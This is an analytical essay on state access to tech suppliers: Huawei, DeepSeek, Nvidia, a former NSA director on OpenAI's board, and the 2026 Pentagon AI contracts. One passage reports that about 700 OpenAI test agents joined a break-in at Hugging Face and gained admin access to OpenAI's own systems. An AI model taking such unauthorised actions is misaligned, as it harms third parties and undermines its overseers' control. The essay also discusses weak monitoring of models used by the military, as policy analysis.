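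The oversight board of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risk from Huawei in the long term. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) repeated that judgement. In 2021 the board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software, though the company had fixed the individual flaws that the centre reported in 2020.

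The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quoted this finding. It is credible because it came from a British intelligence agency that had years of access and every reason to look for sabotage. A Huawei executive sat on the board that unanimously approved the criticism of the company's engineering, which makes that criticism hard to dismiss as American propaganda.

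Still, the NCSC's opinion covered only the defects it had found, and inspectors who cannot match the source code to the binary can't rule out others. Bad engineering also makes sabotage harder to recognise. The Germans who ran Crypto AG wanted weaknesses that they could pass off as mistakes, and such a weakness would be hard to pick out in a product with hundreds of real mistakes. China also would not need a back door, since any state that discovered the ordinary flaws could try to use them.

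### Why Britain ordered removal in 2020

In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei in the country's telecoms networks but restrict its role. The NCSC (2020) advised operators to exclude high-risk suppliers from the core of a network, which controls connections and handles users' data, and to limit them to 35% of the edge, the outer parts such as masts. Australia had rejected such a division because it thought 5G would blur the line between core and edge. British officials thought they could keep the two separate, and that a cap was safer than depending on only one or two other manufacturers.

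The NCSC's advice listed five reasons for treating Huawei as high-risk, and China's National Intelligence Law was only one. The others were Huawei's large market share, Chinese cyber attacks on Britain, the company's poor engineering and the American sanctions that threatened its supplies. The NCSC told operators not to assume that every high-risk supplier would be Chinese.

Four months later the United States tightened those sanctions. From May 2020, manufacturers anywhere in the world needed an American licence to make chips that Huawei had designed with American technology, which nearly every chip designer uses. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to put other companies' processors into products designed for its own, which it doubted Huawei could do safely, or build chips with entirely new tools, which it thought would normally take decades. Analysts in Banbury would then face unfamiliar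 products made under pressure with untested tools. Because the centre belonged to a sanctioned company, Huawei might not even be allowed to send it the designs.

On 14 July 2020 ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) gave the sanctions as the reason. Michelle Donelan later made the deadline legally binding as digital secretary (UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued*). The centre stayed open because Huawei moved it in November 2020 into a separate company that the sanctions did not cover.

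So Britain expelled Huawei after losing confidence that it could keep inspecting the equipment, and no discovery of spying prompted the decision. American officials had failed to convince Britain that the equipment was too dangerous to use, but they then made it too difficult to check. The timetable fits this explanation, since a government that had found a back door would be unlikely to leave the equipment in place for seven years. Politics probably mattered too. Washington had pressed London for months, 38 Conservative members of parliament had rebelled over Huawei in March, and President Trump claimed credit for persuading countries to drop the company.

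### The NSA inside Huawei

In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had itself broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. The operation, called Shotgiant, gave the agency access to the source code of some products and to employees' emails, including those of Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei.

The NSA wanted to learn whether Huawei worked with the Chinese army. It also wanted to learn how to exploit the company's equipment, because many of the agency's targets used it. In pursuing the second aim, the NSA was doing to Huawei's customers what American officials feared China would do, as William Plummer, a Huawei executive, pointed out at the time.

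The published documents contain no proof that Huawei spied for Beijing. This is weak evidence in the company's favour. The NSA was reading Huawei's mail, and American officials later had strong reasons to publish anything incriminating, but agencies often withhold what they know to protect their sources, and the reporters did not publish everything they had.

### European networks in 2026

The European Union agreed on recommended measures for 5G in January 2020 and left each country to decide about individual suppliers. By June 2023, only ten of the 27 members had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. Sweden had banned Huawei outright in 2020. Germany, which depended on Huawei far more, reached an agreement with its operators in 2024. They had to remove Chinese components from the core network by the end of 2026 and replace Chinese management software in the outer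 network by the end of 2029, but could keep Chinese antennas.

Opinions on Huawei still differed widely in 2025, when it emerged that the company was supplying the systems Spain uses to store court-approved wiretaps. Senior Republicans in Congress asked for a review of American intelligence sharing with Madrid. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making the exclusion of high-risk suppliers compulsory. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove a supplier's key components after the EU listed it as high-risk. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Huawei's objection, that the EU would be judging suppliers by their country of origin instead of by technical evidence, fairly described the Commission's intention.

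### DeepSeek's app and its servers in China

DeepSeek, founded in Hangzhou in 2023 and financed by a Chinese hedge fund, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. Its app soon topped Apple's American download chart. The company disclosed in its privacy policy that it kept users' data, including their prompts, uploaded files and typing rhythms, on servers in China. A Chinese agency could therefore ask the company for users' conversations.

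Governments reacted within weeks.

| Government | Date | Restriction | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | Data protection authority blocked the app | Inadequate answers about personal data |
| Taiwan | February 2025 | Ban in government agencies | Data leaking to China |
| Australia | February 2025 | Ban on government devices | Unacceptable security risk |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Pause in new downloads until April | Breaches of privacy law |
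| Germany (Berlin regulator) | June 2025 | Request that Apple and Google remove the app | Unlawful transfers to China |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Ban in public administration | Chinese state access to data |

Several American states and federal bodies, including Texas and the Navy, also told staff not to use DeepSeek. Privacy regulators wanted to know whether the company obeyed local privacy law, and it could in principle satisfy them, as it did in South Korea. Security officials objected instead to the power of the Chinese state, which DeepSeek can't change.

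South Korea's regulator made the most concrete finding, that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts without their consent to a cloud company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. DeepSeek said it did this to improve its service, and stopped in April. The finding proves that DeepSeek handled data carelessly, but because the recipient was a business, it doesn't establish whether any intelligence agency saw the prompts. DeepSeek's security was also poor. In January the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories open to anyone on the internet.

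DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, which helped get it blocked. China's foreign ministry said that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally. Like Google's denial of "direct access" in 2013, this may be true without addressing the concern of critics, who fear demands that Chinese law allows.

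### What American officials alleged

In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report published in April 2025, the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and shaping its answers to suit the Party. The committee said the data passed through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the Pentagon lists as having military ties. It also alleged that DeepSeek had copied the abilities of American models and trained on restricted Nvidia chips.

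The first accusation relied on a finding by the Canadian security company Feroot that DeepSeek's login page contained code that could connect to China Mobile. Researchers who tested logins in North America saw no data going to China Mobile, but could not rule this out for other users. Anyone can confirm that the app avoids subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. Chinese rules require this of every public chatbot, so it is evidence that DeepSeek obeys the state on censorship, but not that it helps the state spy.

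In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to, and that it was sharing information about its users with Beijing. He added that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese army and related bodies. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions, and the official published no evidence for the claim about user data.

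The procurement records are the easiest evidence to check, but also the least revealing. They suggest that the Chinese army uses DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download for free. The official said the company's help went beyond this. If so, DeepSeek's tie to its government would be roughly similar to those that several American labs openly have to theirs. Sharing users' data would be far more serious for a foreign customer, but the only public evidence of it is an unnamed official's statement.

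### The same model without the company

DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model answers. Anyone with suitable computers can run the models without contacting the company. If a ministry runs one on an isolated machine, DeepSeek never receives the ministry's conversations and so cannot be made to hand them over under Article 7.

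Microsoft has treated DeepSeek's app and its R1 model differently. Its president, Brad Smith, told senators in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use the app because of where the data went and the risk of propaganda. At the time, Microsoft was offering R1 to customers on its own servers. The Czech cyber security agency's warning about DeepSeek similarly exempted models that run locally and have no contact with DeepSeek's servers.

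Running the weights locally doesn't remove what training put into them. The security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write software and found serious weaknesses in 19% of its answers. When the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet, an irrelevant detail, the share rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike suspected an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line. The cause may not matter much to a user whose code is insecure, but it matters for judging the company. As with Huawei's defects, nobody has shown intent. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese official claims more often than American models did. CAISI works for a rival government, but anyone can repeat its tests because the weights are public.

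### China summons Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for advanced chips to report their location, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

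Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors or "kill switches". David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that building them in would be a gift to hackers, and recalled the failure of the Clipper chip in the 1990s. That explains why Nvidia would not want a back door, but it doesn't address the Chinese concern that the US government might one day require one. A bill then before Congress would have required location checks on exported chips.

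Nvidia's case closely resembles Huawei's. In both, a government pointed to what a rival state might force a supplier to do, and the supplier could offer only its word and its commercial interest in response. China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and Huawei is the leading maker of these. Western exclusions of Huawei had similarly helped Ericsson and Nokia. Nvidia was also under suspicion in the United States, where the Republican chairman of the House committee accused it in January 2026 of having given DeepSeek technical help that later benefited the Chinese army.

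### How Chinese users compared DeepSeek and ChatGPT

People in a supplier's home state see its connection to that state differently from people abroad. For *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025, all of whom had recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product. Respondents rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT from 1 to 5 on cognitive trust, which covered competence and reliability, and on affective (emotional) trust, which included their willingness to share their work, feelings and ideas with the system.

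DeepSeek scored slightly higher on competence, 3.58 against 3.50, and clearly higher on emotional trust, 3.44 against 3.18. The researchers then compared people with low and high trust in the Chinese government (one standard deviation below and above average).

| Trust in government | Competence: DeepSeek | Competence: ChatGPT | Emotional trust: DeepSeek | Emotional trust: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
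| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People who trusted the government rated both systems higher, perhaps because they are more trusting in general or tend to give higher ratings in surveys. But the difference was much larger for DeepSeek, whose lead in emotional trust was 0.09 points among people with little trust in the government and 0.43 points among those with a lot. Being subject to Chinese authority seems to have made DeepSeek more attractive to confide in for people with high trust in the government, the opposite of its effect on officials in Canberra or Prague.

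Huang and colleagues did not ask whether people believed that DeepSeek had ties to the state, or tell some of them about such ties and compare their answers with the others'. The results are therefore consistent with the idea that a state link can raise trust at home, but they don't prove it. The sample was mostly young, and some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise officials. DeepSeek was also a source of national pride that spring, and people who trust the government may simply be prouder of Chinese successes.

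## A former NSA director on OpenAI's board

OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in June 2024, only four months after he left the agency. He also joined the committee that reviews the safety of OpenAI's models. Critics feared that his appointment could influence the company even without government orders, whereas foreign governments judged Huawei and DeepSeek by what Beijing could order them to do.

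### Nakasone's record and OpenAI's reasons

Nakasone, an Army general, took charge of the NSA and Cyber Command in 2018 under President Trump and kept both posts under President Biden until he retired in February 2024 (Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility*, 2024). He also argued publicly for renewing Section 702, the law behind PRISM, which Congress did in April 2024 (AI News' *Former NSA Head Paul Nakasone Joins OpenAI Board*). The law lets the government make companies like OpenAI hand over foreigners' messages.

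OpenAI (2024) gave security as its reason for the appointment. It wanted to protect its training supercomputers, customer data and model weights, and to learn how AI could detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. Its announcement did not mention selling to the government.

The company also needed credibility. Its previous board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and most of those directors lost their seats when he returned. Several leaders of its safety work then quit. In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, and Nakasone joined it a few weeks later.

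Nakasone was still on both the board and the committee in late June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and his departure does not appear to have been announced by early December. The board seat is part-time. He also founded an institute for national defence at Vanderbilt University, where he is a research professor and advises the chancellor.

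### Snowden's warning and the case for the appointment

Edward Snowden responded the next day. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," he wrote, and said there was "only one reason" to appoint an NSA director. He also called the appointment a "calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth", as quoted in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director* (Roytburg, 2024). Snowden didn't state the reason, but he presumably meant that the NSA would gain access to users' conversations.

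A day later, Snowden also warned about combining AI with the huge amounts of surveillance data that agencies already hold, The Decoder reported. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had a similar concern. He expected mass surveillance to become the biggest use of AI, so he saw "some solid logic" in the appointment, the technology journalist Kevin Okemwa reported.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI has secretly passed conversations to the NSA, but AI labs now openly supply models to intelligence agencies. The NSA has used Anthropic's Mythos model, so it can evidently obtain AI tools without Nakasone's help.

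The need to protect OpenAI from spies could explain the appointment, so Snowden was wrong that only one reason could. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the result of a very expensive training run. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets while secretly working for Chinese companies. Few people know more about how a state breaks into a company than a former director of the NSA, which broke into Huawei.

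Senator Mark Warner called Nakasone a "huge get" and praised his realism about China (Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*). Warner chaired the committee that oversees the NSA at the time, so he knew Nakasone's work well but was hardly a neutral judge of the agency. The argument about theft grew stronger in December 2026, when VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work on breaking encryption.

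A third possible reason is that OpenAI wanted government contracts. It removed a ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, five months before Nakasone arrived, so he can't have started its move towards the Pentagon, though the company may have chosen him partly because of it. Any of the three motives would make a former NSA director attractive, so we can infer little from the appointment alone about which one mattered.

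### What one director can do

A director can't simply hand over users' conversations. Directors vote on major decisions and question managers, but they don't run the databases. Delaware law lets a director inspect company records for purposes related to the job, but a request for chat logs would be hard to justify on those grounds. Employees would also have to carry it out.

The NSA also has little need for such a favour to get a foreigner's conversations, because it can use Section 702. Secret help would be more useful for getting the conversations of Americans, whom the agency generally can't target without a court order. But that help would be illegal, and Nakasone would risk prosecution to help a former employer.

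His seat on the Safety and Security Committee is a more realistic source of influence. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Managers brief the committee on the safety of major models before release. In October 2025 OpenAI made commitments about the committee to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who were reviewing its new corporate structure. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that the committee can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

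When O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, asked whether the committee had ever used this power, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays and that its questions had held up other releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by a group of OpenAI's critics, called this encouraging but noted that the reasons for the delays remain unknown. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee was worried about users' safety, theft or an agency's wishes.

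Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research company Gartner, doubted from the start that Nakasone would have much power. In an article carried by Nordot, she said she was glad to see him on the board but thought it would not know what was going on "half the time". She also expected him to stay no more than two years, but he has stayed longer.

An incident in July 2026 supported her point about information. Around 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible for the break-in, so its managers couldn't have told the directors during that time. Not For Private Gain adds that the committee's members are all part-time and have no known staff of their own.

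OpenAI had appointed Nakasone to help keep its systems secure, so the incident is also evidence against the benefits the company promised. It is weak evidence about Nakasone himself, because nobody outside the company knows whether he had asked for better monitoring or whether managers had told the committee about earlier failures.

Nakasone's past service creates a further problem, because people who leave the NSA must keep its secrets for life. Suppose he had learned there that an agency could break into a product OpenAI relies on. He would have a duty to warn the company but could go to prison for doing so without the government's permission. He might recommend replacing the product without explaining why, but if he said nothing, his colleagues could not conclude that the product was safe. His secrecy obligation also weakens any assurance he might give users, because a former NSA director,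 unlike most of Crypto AG's staff, might know of a secret arrangement and be unable to reveal it.

### How to tell expertise from influence

The Delaware commitments require directors of OpenAI's for-profit company to consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security. Nakasone sits on the company's board and on the board of the nonprofit that controls it. He would break this rule if he delayed a model merely to please the NSA. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a retired general may sincerely believe that a well-equipped NSA serves that purpose. He could then favour the agency without feeling any conflict.

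In March 2026, after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems, Nakasone defended Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, calling the label "just not right" (Axios' *"Not a supply chain risk"* (2026)). This makes it harder to see him as a mouthpiece for the administration or for OpenAI's sales team. He also said that all the labs should work with the government and that Americans needed to trust "us", meaning the NSA and the other intelligence agencies, although he had left the NSA two years earlier.

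At the same event, he said that surveillance must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and presidential orders. This would reassure Americans more than Germans, because the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad and FISA lets the NSA target them.

The committee's records would be the best evidence of how he uses his position. If he mainly contributes expertise, they should show him pressing managers about stolen passwords, insider threats and access to the weights, and the company should be catching intruders sooner as a result. Signs of undue influence would include him helping to approve a government deployment despite risks that had delayed a commercial one, or an agency's request reaching managers through him instead of through the lawyers. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract.

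Outsiders can already run a weaker test by comparing labs. Of the three labs that told the NSA about their progress towards breaking encryption, only OpenAI has Nakasone on its board. Something other than his influence must explain the other two labs' disclosures, and it may explain OpenAI's as well.

### Other moves between labs and government

Most of the officials who have joined OpenAI came from defence or policy jobs, not intelligence. Sasha Baker, formerly the Pentagon's acting policy chief, became the head of OpenAI's national security policy team. In June 2026 the company hired Dean Ball, the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, to run a new policy group (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*).

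Dan Driscoll went from government to OpenAI faster than Nakasone did. He left his post as Secretary of the Army in September 2026, and OpenAI announced on 2 November that he would advise it on national security (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*). OpenAI said he would focus on working with American allies. An allied defence ministry may find itself discussing OpenAI's products with someone it dealt with months earlier as a senior American official. That could reassure ministries that want closer ties with Washington, but it could also worry those that fear depending on the United States.

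Anthropic has recruited more directly from intelligence agencies. Its national security advisory council, announced in August 2025, included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who had led the NSA's cybersecurity work. The council can advise but can't stop a release, so its members have less formal power than Nakasone.

Technology executives have also joined the military. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four of them as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief. The Army is not an intelligence agency, but these officers could work for it and a supplier at the same time, a more immediate conflict of interest than a former job creates. The Army said they would not work on projects that could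 benefit their companies financially.

The closest precedent for Nakasone is Keith Alexander, who directed the NSA when Snowden leaked its documents and joined Amazon's board in September 2020. The next year the NSA chose Amazon for a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon had been building cloud services for the CIA since 2013 and was a strong candidate with or without Alexander, so the choice is less suspicious than it looks.

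### No measured loss of users

No published study appears to have measured whether Nakasone's appointment drove away OpenAI users or customers. The company's figures rule out a mass departure. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 200 million by the end of August 2024, eleven weeks after he joined the board. Paid business users, who often have more secrets to protect, rose from 600,000 in April 2024 to a million in September.

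Growth could still have hidden some losses, since OpenAI had released a better model in May and made it free. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 37% in the year after Alexander joined, but that growth could also have hidden losses, since the pandemic was driving customers to every cloud provider. Snowden's post shows that the appointment angered a well-informed critic, but there is no evidence of how many people acted on his advice.

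### Cooling-off periods, disclosure and recusal

American law restricts what former officials may do for a new employer more than whom they may work for. Three- and four-star officers may not lobby the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, for two years after retiring. Nakasone could therefore join OpenAI's board four months after he retired, as long as he didn't lobby the department. His lobbying ban ended in early 2026, around the time OpenAI agreed to supply the department's classified network. There is no public evidence that he had any part in that deal.

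A longer ban, or a ban on taking the job at all, would make it harder for officials to use fresh contacts or to favour a future employer while still in office. But knowledge of how attackers work goes out of date, so a lab that had to wait several years would get a less useful adviser. Waiting may also do little to weaken loyalties, judging by Nakasone's use of "us".

A lab could take the easier step of disclosing which directors hold security clearances and which still work for the government, without revealing any secrets. OpenAI did not say in its 2024 announcement whether Nakasone had kept a clearance. This information would help outsiders judge a director's assurances, because someone with a clearance may know more than they can say.

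The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, was more open about Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He also advises CAISI, the government's testing centre. The Foundation promised in a footnote to its announcement that, as a CAISI adviser, he would recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This helps protect the government's tests from his ties to OpenAI, but the Foundation did not explain what he would do when OpenAI's committee discussed CAISI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is hard to apply to the committee because it meets in confidence.

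Recusal would be more awkward for Nakasone. The NSA decides which models the government's early-access scheme covers, so he might miss most major releases if he stepped aside from everything involving his old agency. The committee would also lose his advice on the security questions he knows best. A narrower rule could exclude him only from decisions about defence and intelligence contracts, demands for users' data, and requests such as the administration's call to pause work on breaking encryption. OpenAI may already have such a rule, but it has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

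## What the Pentagon contracts of 2026 allowed and forbade

If outsiders can read a lab's contract with an agency, they can judge it more easily than a director's private influence, because it states what the agency may do with the lab's model. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted the company. OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems instead, and published parts of its contract.

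### What Anthropic had already allowed

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner companies. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the terms of use in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 they were looser than the terms for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. An analyst could presumably have asked Claude to summarise a foreign general's intercepted emails.

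Anthropic kept two red lines for all customers: no mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. It had no technical means of enforcing either. The Pentagon and its contractors ran the model, and Anthropic couldn't see their prompts. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

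The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### From "all lawful uses" to the blacklist

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two red lines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful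 use" into all its AI contracts.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since he would be treating Anthropic as dangerous in one case and indispensable in the other. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

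At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. His formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

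Congress wrote the supply chain law to address the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Hegseth was treating an American company much as Western governments had treated Huawei, but he objected to the company's own views, not to the laws of a foreign state.

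### The clauses OpenAI published

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contacted Michael one day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and the two had a framework within 24 hours, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. They reached an agreement on 27 February. The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

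OpenAI had nevertheless accepted "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording that Anthropic had rejected. It argued that this wording did not allow mass domestic surveillance, because the Pentagon already considered that illegal and the contract made this explicit. By contrast, OpenAI had said of its earlier contract, from June 2025, that every use had to follow the company's own policies, which banned the development or use of weapons, as Harper reported for DefenseScoop.

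"All lawful purposes" covers anything the law does not forbid. The government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law forbids, and in intelligence matters they often do so in secret. The Bush administration, for example, maintained that its warrantless wiretapping after 2001 was lawful. Some of the rules that OpenAI's contract cites are also easy to change. Executive Order 12333 governs much American spying abroad, and any president can rewrite it without Congress.

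The weapons clause is narrower than the red line. The Pentagon may not use the model to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". Where no rule requires human control, the clause sets no limit. The contract cites Pentagon directive 3000.09, which requires testing and human judgement but does not ban autonomous weapons, and which the Pentagon can amend. OpenAI says its contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes will not loosen the limits. But in the published clauses, only the directive carries a date that could fix a particular version. The year in "FISA Act of 1978" is part of the name of a law that Congress has amended many times, including to add Section 702.

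The February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The word "unconstrained" weakens this ban, because almost all government monitoring has some constraint, such as a court's approval or an internal rule. A lawyer could argue that the clause permitted any monitoring that was subject to a rule.

The word "private" left another gap. Axios' *Scoop* on the contract pointed out that it did not clearly cover the location, web browsing and financial records that American agencies buy from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. In December 2023 Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA and now on OpenAI's board, confirmed to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency bought records of Americans' internet traffic, which show which computers communicated but not what people wrote. Human analysts could not read through millions of such records,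 but an AI model could combine them into profiles of individuals, the kind of surveillance Amodei said the law had not anticipated.

### What changed on 2 March

Critics, including some OpenAI employees, attacked the deal over the weekend, and some users moved to Claude. Altman told his staff that the hurried announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and he asked Michael to rework the contract. On 2 March OpenAI published two new sentences for it. Axios reported that the parties had not yet formally signed them, although OpenAI presents them as part of the agreement.

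The first sentence bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including by using commercially acquired personal information. The table gives the most natural reading of the published text before and after the change.

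| Use of the model | 28 February | 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring Americans' private messages without any legal limit | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tracking an American with location data from a broker | Apparently allowed if lawful | Forbidden if deliberate |
| Reading Americans' messages collected while spying on a foreigner | Allowed under existing rules | Apparently still allowed |
| Monitoring a foreigner abroad for foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed |

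The amendment closes the most obvious gap, and it could protect a single American, whereas OpenAI's red line refers only to mass surveillance. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out incidental collection, such as the emails that Americans send to a foreign official under surveillance. An analyst who then asks the model what one of those Americans wrote is certainly acting deliberately, yet the government has long argued that searching messages it already holds lawfully is not a new act of surveillance.

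The sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean either that the ban adds to existing law or that it forbids only what the law already forbids. The mention of purchased data supports the first reading, because agencies generally regard buying such data as legal, and a ban that only repeated the law would hardly need to mention it.

"U.S. persons" is a legal term that covers citizens, permanent residents and most American companies. Adding "nationals" brings in a small group, mainly people from American Samoa, who are nationals but not citizens. A French student in Boston on a temporary visa is neither a U.S. person nor a national. The word "domestic" may also exclude an American living in Paris, though the second sentence doesn't repeat that word.

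These clauses give foreigners abroad almost no protection. The contract requires a "defined foreign intelligence purpose" when intelligence work involves private information, which is a broad category. Anthropic's red line on surveillance also protected only Americans. Neither agreement gives the Pentagon the conversations that a German types into ChatGPT or Claude, since both concern what officials may do with the model. A German official may still worry that an American analyst will use the same model to read his intercepted emails, which neither company's published limits prevent.

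### Keeping the NSA out

OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the Pentagon had affirmed its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use the company's services. Serving them would require a new agreement. The affirmation is not among the clauses OpenAI published, so outsiders can't tell whether it is binding or only a statement of the Pentagon's intentions.

Altman described the requirement slightly differently, as "a follow-on modification" to the contract. Either way, the two parties could agree to lift the exclusion, and OpenAI has not promised to tell the public if they do. People could object before the exclusion is lifted, but only if they learn of the negotiations. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that democratic processes should close the gaps before intelligence agencies got access. He wrote that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence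 agencies".

The exclusion's boundaries are also uncertain. The Defense Intelligence Agency is part of the Pentagon and presumably falls under it. The CIA is outside the Pentagon and would need its own contract anyway. Cyber Command, which shares a director with the NSA, is a military command, and the published wording doesn't clearly exclude it. Poulson has reported on a $3.5 million contract under which OpenAI provides the command with "AI platform training". This contract shows that OpenAI can work for an organization close to the NSA without breaching the exclusion.

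### Who should decide what is allowed

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei was not elected, unlike the president and the members of Congress who make the laws. A company whose limits seem sensible today might later refuse to help in a war that its executives dislike. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line, which an officer under attack would not have time to do.

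Anthropic replied that it was only declining to sell a product for uses it considered unsafe. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's argument about the purchase seems the stronger one, because a supplier has no veto when the customer can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

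Another weakness of the argument from democracy is that Congress, which is also part of elected government, has passed no law on what AI may do with purchased data. If "lawful" means whatever Congress hasn't yet forbidden, officials gain new powers without a vote each time the technology improves. The company's red line filled that gap, though a private contract is a poor substitute for a statute.

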